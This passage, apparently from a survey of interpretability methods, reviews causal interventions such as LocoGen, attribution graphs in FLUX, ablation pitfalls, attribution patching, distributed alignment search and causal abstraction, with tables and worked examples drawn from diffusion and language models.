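The single site in the text encoder is specific to some models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL or the image generator DeepFloyd. The first two Stable Diffusion versions use a single CLIP text encoder, while Stable Diffusion XL combines two and DeepFloyd uses a different kind, T5. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layers.

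They therefore tried another method, LocoGen. Normally, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt. LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers a different one:

1. Most layers receive the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh".
2. A small group of adjacent layers receives a prompt without the artist's name, such as "a painting".
3. The method tries every group of that size and finds the one that lowers the CLIP score with the original prompt the most.
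4. It looks for the smallest group that lowers the score past a set threshold.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt at two cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style (starting at layer 8) or change an object (starting at layer 6). In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, removing a style took three layers, starting at layer 45, and changing an object took five, starting at layer 15. The locations were the same in a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in the original, which suggests that they depend more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data.

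A low CLIP score could also mean that the intervention had spoiled the picture. So Basu, Rezaei and colleagues showed five people 132 pairs of images, one made with the intervention and one without, and asked whether the style, object or fact had changed. Their answers confirmed the effect 92.6% of the time.

In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled a fact varied from prompt to prompt. Those that controlled the identity of "The British Monarch" started at layer 6, and those for "The President of the United States" started at layer 12. Knowing where a model handles one fact may therefore be little help in finding where it handles another.

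### Why restoring and replacing give different answers

The 2023 study found that most cross-attention layers had little effect, but the 2024 study removed a style by changing two or three of them. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues explain that causal tracing measures indirect effects and LocoGen measures direct effects, although Pearl uses these terms differently.

Let X = 0 stand for the original prompt and X = 1 for the replacement, and let M be the text that the chosen layers receive. LocoGen keeps the original prompt everywhere else and changes only M, so it measures

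Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Changing the prompt only at the chosen layers measures Pearl's natural indirect effect through those layers. To measure the natural direct effect, researchers would have to change the prompt everywhere except at those layers. Causal tracing also measures an indirect effect, but it starts from the corrupted prompt.

| Measurement | Prompt in the rest of the model | Change at the chosen layers | Compared with |
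|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupted | One layer gets its clean activations | The corrupted run |
| LocoGen | Original | A few layers receive another prompt | The original run |
| Pearl's natural direct effect | Replaced | None: they still receive the original prompt | The original run |

Neither paper describes the two methods this way, but doing so resolves most of the conflict. A style may need the artist's name at two cross-attention layers, just as the output in the earlier example needed both A and B. In that case, restoring only one layer has no effect, but changing the prompt at both layers removes the style.

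The methods also change different things. Causal tracing copies a layer's whole activation, which may already contain the results of earlier layers and steps, while LocoGen changes only the text that enters the chosen layers. Self-attention layers may do so well in causal tracing because cross-attention brings the style into the image representation, which then carries it through the other layers. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues note that in Stable Diffusion 2.1 several layers could each restore an object independently. If so, removing the information from any one of them might have no effect.

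Later summaries can easily lose this distinction. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) cites work by Basu and others for the view that cross-attention brings in the prompt's content while self-attention handles the layout. The LocoGen results fit the claim about content, but the 2023 study concluded that cross-attention layers were mostly not causally important. Prompt-to-Prompt shows that cross-attention can affect layout too.

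### Using attention to choose what to test

LocoGen finds the right layers by trial and error. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to predict them instead. It studies the diffusion transformers PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX.1 (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks).

For each block, they measured how much the words of interest contributed to the image patches. They used the same quantity as Kobayashi and colleagues, the length of the attention-weighted and projected value vectors, summed over heads. They averaged it over patches, prompts and random starts, then chose the blocks with the highest scores.

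The researchers then tested the choice of blocks by changing the prompt those blocks received. For a prompt like "the Batman walking through a desert", the chosen blocks received "a character walking through a desert", while the others kept the original. If Batman disappeared from the image, the chosen blocks were necessary for drawing him, at least with that replacement. In FLUX, the prompt's vectors change from block to block, so the researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the text vectors from one run into the other.

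In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt at four blocks was enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Other styles were spread across more blocks, typically six to eight for Picasso and about 12 for Van Gogh. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities were easier to remove this way than animals. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α.

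Zarei and colleagues also compared their choice of six blocks in PixArt-α with a search through all 28 groups of six neighbouring blocks. The table shows how much each method lowered two automatic measures of style.

| Method | Fall in CLIP score (from 0.2255) | Fall in style similarity (from 0.8481) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best group found by search | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

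The attention-based choice achieved about 85% of the effect of the search with roughly one twenty-eighth of the work. This is good evidence that attention weights contain causal information when combined with the values. But the search did better even though it was limited to neighbouring blocks, so the blocks with the highest contributions were not the most effective set.

Zarei and colleagues also used the locations for retraining. Updating only five blocks of PixArt-α removed styles about as well as updating the whole model, with less harm to other styles and about 30% less memory.

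### Attribution graphs in FLUX

Replacing the prompt at a block shows that the block matters, but not what happens to the information there. *DifFRACT* addresses this by applying transcoders and attribution graphs to the fast version of FLUX.1, which generates an image in four denoising steps. Ameisen and colleagues had already used both methods on language models.

The transcoders replace the MLPs in the first 16 of the 19 blocks with separate text and image streams. Each block needs one transcoder per stream, so there are 32 in total, with 49,152 features each. An MLP in FLUX receives very different inputs at different denoising steps, so each transcoder adjusts its input to the step t before computing its features:

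x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

features = ReLU(W x′ + b)

Here x is the MLP's input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. W, b and the functions scale and shift are learned. Without the adjustment for t, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

To build a graph, the researchers choose one feature as the target, such as an image feature that responds to red regions. They run FLUX on a prompt, freeze the attention weights and add back the transcoders' errors, as Ameisen and colleagues did. The contribution of an earlier feature to the target is then

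contribution = z × (g ⊙ gate) · f

where z is the earlier feature's activation and f is the direction it writes in. The gate is a set of factors by which FLUX scales the MLP's output, and g measures how strongly a change in the residual stream at that point would affect the target. Because joint attention connects the two streams, a text feature can contribute to an image feature and the other way round.

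These contributions, together with those from the transcoders' errors and the original inputs, add up to the target's value before the ReLU, apart from a constant. The method then repeats the calculation for the most important earlier features. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The graph starts with around 10,000 nodes, and the researchers shrink it by combining copies of the same feature at different positions and dropping the weakest contributions.

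### From the prompt to the picture

The researchers made graphs for 20 combinations of a prompt and an image feature at each of the four denoising steps. At the first step, sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total contributions in the graphs. By the last step, they accounted for 5.4%, and sources in the image stream accounted for the rest. Connections between the two streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all connections.

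An intervention confirmed that the early steps matter. The researchers suppressed text features for "cat" during either the first two steps or the last two, using 12 prompts about cats with three random starts each. Early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while late suppression of the same strength removed it from none.

This fits what Hertz and colleagues saw when they copied maps only in the early steps. The prompt's content can still matter at the end, because by then the picture contains the cat. A graph of a late step shows image features affecting other image features, but the prompt may have helped create those features two steps earlier. Each graph covers only one step, so it can't show that connection.

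The timing also depends on the model. In the slower version of FLUX.1, the image stream's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9% over comparable noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it rose from 8.5% to only 63.9%, so text had a substantial influence for longer.

### Testing the graphs on finished images

*DifFRACT* also reports ten sets of interventions in which annotators compared images with and without a change, not knowing which intervention had produced each image. The researchers multiplied a feature's activation by a chosen number, often a large negative one. Multiplying by zero would switch the feature off, while multiplying by −30 reverses its effect and makes it 30 times as strong. The results show that the features can change the picture, but not that the model normally uses them at anything like this strength.

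The most careful comparison used objects with a typical colour. When a prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. The graph for the image feature "red" suggested that this happens because text features associating stop signs with red outweigh those for "white". The researchers multiplied the "red" feature and three other features by −80, and compared several ways of choosing the other three. The table covers eight prompts, with 30 random starts each.

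| How they chose the three other features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

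The graph-based choice of features produced the requested colour most often, but its lead over features that are often active together with "red" was not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, which was a clearer advantage but still an uncertain one. The gap was 7.9 percentage points when one person labelled the images, but only 2.5 points, and no longer significant, when a vision-language model labelled them. The graph-based choice also did better in the slower version of FLUX.1 and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, again according to a vision-language model.

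Another experiment used the graph to separate an object from its associations. For "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers suppressed either text features for the bat or features for related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the related features kept the object's shape but made it unrecognizable as a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when they suppressed the features for the bat. The direction of the result held when the vision-language model judged the images, but the 87.5% figure fell to 37.5% because the model still classified many of the plain sticks as bats.

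The graphs also contain negative connections. One text feature, active on the word "dog", appeared to inhibit image features for cats. Reversing this feature on dog prompts never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features produced one in 2.8% of images. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. This suggests that the text feature does inhibit cat features, though the researchers also suppressed the dog features at a different strength in the combined test.

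The researchers also tested whether an image feature for reflections comes from a similar feature in the previous layer, as the graph suggested. Suppressing the earlier feature made the reflection fade in 44 images, and the water or mirror surface stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the later feature made the reflection fade in 48 images, and the surface stayed intact in 18. As a control, they suppressed two features in the earlier layer that had little weight in the graph, and none of the 85 images changed.

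### Explaining failures

Some of the experiments examine why FLUX gets a prompt wrong, which attention maps leave unclear. In one type of error, a colour spreads to the wrong object. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for the image feature "blue" contained small contributions from text features for "red". Across 16 similar prompts, multiplying those features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. The features can therefore cause the error, but it is less certain that they do so in ordinary use, because their normal contributions were 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones.

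A prompt such as "a room without a cat" usually produces a cat anyway. For 16 prompts of this kind, FLUX left the cat out of only 8.75% of images. The text stream contained features for emptiness that were active on the word "without". Amplifying them raised the figure to only 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The researchers conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but the information doesn't reach the image stream. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that these emptiness features have little effect on whether the cat appears.

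FLUX's features for numbers seem to push the number of objects it draws up or down without setting an exact count. For prompts that asked for five objects, FLUX drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.05. Surprisingly, amplifying those for "five" also raised it, to 6.44.

### What the graphs leave out

Each graph explains one feature in one layer and stream, at one position and one denoising step, not a whole image. For image features, identifiable earlier features account for 46% of the value the graph is meant to explain. Errors account for 30%, the original inputs for 12%, and the rest is lost when the researchers simplify the graph. The graphs for text features are more complete, with 84% coming from identifiable features.

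The graphs also stop before the 38 blocks that process text and image with shared weights. The effects of an intervention pass through those blocks before reaching the finished image, so a successful test doesn't show what happens inside them. Like the graphs for language models, these graphs don't show why the model attended where it did.

The researchers looked through roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs before choosing their case studies. They kept a graph if it led to a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. The reported failures are therefore useful, but the case studies are not a random sample of what happens inside FLUX.

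### Equal weights and frozen maps in an audio model

*Inside the Latent Flow* (Chen, Yu and He, 2026) tested how much the attention weights matter in SAM Audio, a model that extracts a described sound from a mixture. SAM Audio uses a transformer and a step-by-step process much like that of FLUX. The description enters through cross-attention and through a vector that the model adds to its internal state. The researchers removed each of these pathways in turn. In a separate test, they kept cross-attention but made all its weights equal. The table shows the average change over 2,500 runs, where a larger fall is worse.

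| Measure | Equal attention weights | No cross-attention | No added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | −4.44 | −7.99 | −14.13 |
| Speech intelligibility (STOI) | −0.101 | −0.206 | −0.219 |
| Speech quality (PESQ) | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Signal-to-artifacts ratio (dB) | −3.40 | −9.85 | −10.99 |

Removing the added vector worsened every measure more than removing cross-attention did, including the two measures that are supposed to reflect acoustic detail. The results therefore don't support dividing the roles as neatly as Chen and colleagues do when they conclude that the added vector determines which sound the model extracts, while cross-attention refines its acoustic detail.

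In the column for equal weights, the attention map contains no information about which word matters where, yet the damage was only about 35% to 70% of that caused by removing cross-attention. A good part of the benefit of cross-attention therefore came from the text it delivered, even when that text was distributed the same way everywhere.

Chen and colleagues also froze the maps of individual self-attention layers partway through the 16 steps, after sorting the layers by how much the entropy of their maps changed from step to step. Freezing the stable maps at step 4 reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.05 dB. Freezing the maps that kept changing reduced it by 0.66 dB at step 8 and by 0.26 dB at step 12. These effects are small, but the changes in entropy helped predict which maps the model could stop updating early.

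## When does an intervention mislead?

An intervention misleads when researchers are wrong about what they changed or about why the output did or didn't change. They may zero a mixture of attention heads when they meant to zero one, or decide that a component is unimportant when later layers have made up for its loss. Most known mistakes have a practical remedy, often a second experiment whose result would differ if the researchers had misread the first.

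### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each head in a layer produces its own output, and a matrix then mixes the outputs of all 12 heads before they join the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that was meant to set one head's output to zero but instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after this mixing.

Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head before the mixing gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry after the mixing gives (0, 2), which doesn't match the result of removing either head alone.

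Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods correlated at only 0.057. The methods' lists of the five most important heads had no overlap in either GPT-2 small or the smaller DistilGPT2. Huang's remedy is an automatic test, run before the experiment, that checks whether the code changes only the chosen head's numbers.

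### Scores with no room to move

A correct ablation can still look harmless if the score doesn't reflect its effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but an ablation could make it much less confident on those without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems because it changes with the model's confidence.

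Any ranking of 144 heads has a top five, even if those heads are not special. Huang therefore chose the top five using 100 copying examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average drop as the chosen heads.

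These heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Removing them also hurt addition, and it hurt copying by only 0.139 more. About 8% of random sets showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). When Huang reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the chosen heads affected copying more than addition (p = 0.001). Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, so they may do general work that many tasks depend on.

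### What to put in place of a removed component

Huang's corrected method still sets the head's output to zero, a value it may never take in normal use. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing this head could do a lot of damage even though its output doesn't depend on the input, because later layers were trained with the 100 present. Replacing the output with its average would leave the 100 in place.

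*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state it never reached in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needed the component. For example, if a head's output on a prompt about Mary and John is replaced with its output on a prompt about Lucy and Tom, later layers lose the head's information about Mary and may also receive information about Lucy.

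To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(model with the component set to a, original model)

If another replacement that also carries no information about the input does more damage, the extra damage must then come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model chooses between two names. The table compares each method with patching from a matched prompt that has different names. Li and Janson consider this kind of patching the best of the earlier methods when a suitable prompt exists.

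| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average value | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the zero's effect on later layers. Replacing the component with the best constant can also mislead, because the constant can preserve anything the component contributes equally on every prompt, such as a head's effect of making the model answer with a name.

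Zeroing can also enlarge the circuits researchers find. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining performance required more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages. In a vision transformer, however, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference between zeros and averages, though values from other inputs did slightly worse. The choice of neurons to remove mattered far more than the choice of replacement. A sensible check is to repeat the main experiments with another replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does.

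Activation patching seems safer because it copies values that the model has computed. This helps less when researchers patch only part of a vector, because the patched vector can combine values that don't naturally occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so isn't a natural state.

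Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced unnatural states. Such a state is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The large multipliers in the *DifFRACT* experiments on FLUX could have this effect.

### When other parts make up for the loss

Removing an important component may do little damage because other parts of the network compensate, as the backup heads did in the circuit for choosing the right name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

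They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it.

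In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair, in which a later layer seems to take over the function of the missing one.

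Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that nothing takes over. In their account, some later components oppose the earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier one merely reduces that opposition. To test this, they varied the size of the intervention. Their models judged whether a statement was true, and each statement had a false or true counterpart. They set an important neuron to a value v and defined the dose as

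λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the counterpart minus its value on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the counterpart's value, and at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two.

Suppose the neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 3, the halfway value, removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −3, a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one the false statement produces. On the false statement, setting it to 0 gives a dose of +3, which exaggerates the normal signal. The effect of zeroing therefore depends on the prompt, and researchers who use it don't control the dose.

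Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −3, it normally lowers the right answer's score by 2, but raises it by 1 at λ = 0. Someone who compared only the normal and ablated runs might think a dormant backup had switched on. The effect of a real switch would stay flat over part of the range of λ and then jump.

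Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to three doses for each of 81 later components in four models. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines predicted responses to two further doses with a median error of 9% of the component's response range. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

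This is strong evidence that some apparent self-repair is constant opposition. McGrath and colleagues' late MLPs fit this description because they already worked against the answer before the ablation. The account less clearly covers their attention layers, which Ahmad and colleagues didn't test. The main experiments also used a single true-or-false task and components chosen because their weights were linked to words such as "true" and "wrong". Under both accounts, a small total effect is poor evidence that a component was unimportant in the intact model. Researchers also need to measure its direct effect and check what changed downstream.

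### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Patching every component in a large model takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. If a component's activation is a, and the patch would change it by δ, the estimate for an output score M is

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

One backward pass gives the gradient ∇M for all components. Michel and colleagues ranked heads using nearly the same formula, where the change is the one that would set each head's output to zero.

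The estimate is exact if M changes at a constant rate along the whole path, but transformers contain many nonlinear steps. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They instead add a second-order term that measures how the gradient itself changes through the rest of the network:

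corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The method needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches, the method can divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each step.

As a made-up example, let M(a) = a³ and let the patch change a from 1 to 3.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 6 |
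| Second-order correction, one step | 18 |
| Second-order correction, two steps | 24 |
| Actual patch | 26 |

Using two steps instead of one reduces the remaining error from 8 to 2. In general, the upper bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

The next table shows Zhang and Wang's results for the five components with the largest true effects. The figures are average errors, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

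| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works very well in GPT-2 and Llama on the task of choosing a name. In Pythia, the patch was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, errors were still 40% or more after five steps, so the corrected estimates still can't replace patching on that task.

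In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score, which was 1.32 for this head. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Researchers can use attribution patching to narrow the search, correct the doubtful estimates, and then patch the few components their conclusion depends on.

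### Dormant pathways

A feature such as the position of a name may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a whole head or layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions by learning a direction v for which copying only an activation's component along v changes the output in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output by activating a pathway the model wasn't using.

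Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries the signal. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the hidden state from x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for x = 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

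In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to look for a direction that the model used to represent which of two names came first. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

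| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part of the direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that the name movers' queries don't read. If the direction carries the information, removing this part should make no difference, but in the MLP most of the effect disappeared. Copying the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, so DAS can also find a direction that the model uses.

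Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for a disconnected part can reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit obviously carries the signal, but part of its direction doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so a patch from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels in this small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units can make the two routes swap roles.

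Wu and colleagues also count the MLP direction as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a shift of nearly half is large for a single component, because several components often share a task. Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment on factual recall for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. They think the illusions Makelov and colleagues describe are just facts about how the network represents information.

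The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found, in their own search, that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Their objection shows that the disconnected-part test shouldn't settle the question on its own. The whole-activation patch is harder to dismiss, because if the MLP normally passed on the position, copying its whole activation should have moved the model towards the wrong name.

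To prevent the problem, Grant and colleagues suggest penalizing patched states during the search when they are unlike natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the states more natural without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. They present it as a first step because the penalty applies to all unnatural states and doesn't identify the harmful ones.

### Finding a fact and editing it

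Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that location and showing that the model's behaviour changes, as Meng and colleagues did for factual recall. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the evidence from localization agrees with the evidence from editing for individual facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLPs and used Meng and colleagues' method to insert a false answer at various layers. Then they calculated how much of the variation in editing success they could predict from the layer, the tracing result, or both.

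| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a particular fact added almost nothing to predictions of whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, they were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13).

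Part of this result may come from how little the score varied. The average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

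Their results undermine the common practices of using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit and treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored there. They don't refute causal tracing's account of where information about a fact appears during a run. An edit in one layer may succeed by overriding information that the model gathers in others.

Makelov and colleagues found that an edit of this kind has roughly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the success score fell from a substantial level to below 0.001. The edit may therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the original fact.

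An edit is better evidence of where knowledge is stored if the same edit fails elsewhere, as it did in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Location may also matter more at a finer scale. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editors guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and that its own method, which selects individual neurons, disturbs them less.

Any of these methods is hard to judge without knowing where a model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) warns against evaluating one localization method against another, since a high score would show only that the two agree. It provides a testbed with known locations, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right parameters before they trust it on an ordinary model.

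## Can a causal account of a large network be shown to be the right one?

Nobody has yet shown that a causal account of a large network is the only one that fits. Researchers can show that an account correctly predicts the results of certain interventions and that some rival accounts do not. How much this proves depends on how freely the researchers are allowed to match parts of the account to parts of the network.

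### One variable, many units

A network's units have no labels. They are hard to match to the variables of a readable causal graph because several units may together represent one variable, and one unit may contribute to many behaviours.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The same neurons help with weekdays, clock times and ordinary sums. They form clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron with a cycle of 10 responds the same way to sums of 4 and 14, so the model has to combine several clusters to distinguish them.

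Researchers sometimes call such behaviour emergent. Here the word means only that many units produce the behaviour together and no single unit produces it alone. It doesn't mean that the units can't explain the behaviour, or that the behaviour appeared suddenly as models grew.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network matches a simpler causal model, even if the network spreads each variable over many units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The test needs three things:

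1. a high-level model, which is a small structural causal model of how the network might do the task
2. a map τ, which turns the network's activations into values of the high-level variables
3. a rule that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the high-level model

The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention,

τ(network after the intervention) = high-level model after the paired intervention

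A researcher should therefore get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the high-level model.

Two high-level models could describe a hypothetical network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The other computes T = b + c and then outputs a + T. Both always give the right answer, so we can't tell from their outputs which one the network follows.

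An interchange intervention can distinguish the two high-level models. It runs a model on a base input but sets one variable to the value it has on a source input. This is a form of activation patching in which the high-level model predicts the exact output. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 5), the first model takes S = 4 + 6 = 10 from the source and outputs 10 + 3 = 13. The second takes T = 6 + 5 = 11 and outputs 1 + 11 = 12. If a unit in the network holds S, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 13.

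The network may not have a unit for S, however. Suppose it has two hidden units:

h₁ = S + 2c, h₂ = S − 2c, and output = ¾h₁ + ¼h₂

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 6, 5) | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Base, with h₁ from the source | 20 | −3 | 14.25 |
| Base, with h₂ from the source | 9 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Base, with the average of h₁ and h₂ from the source | 16 | 4 | 13 |

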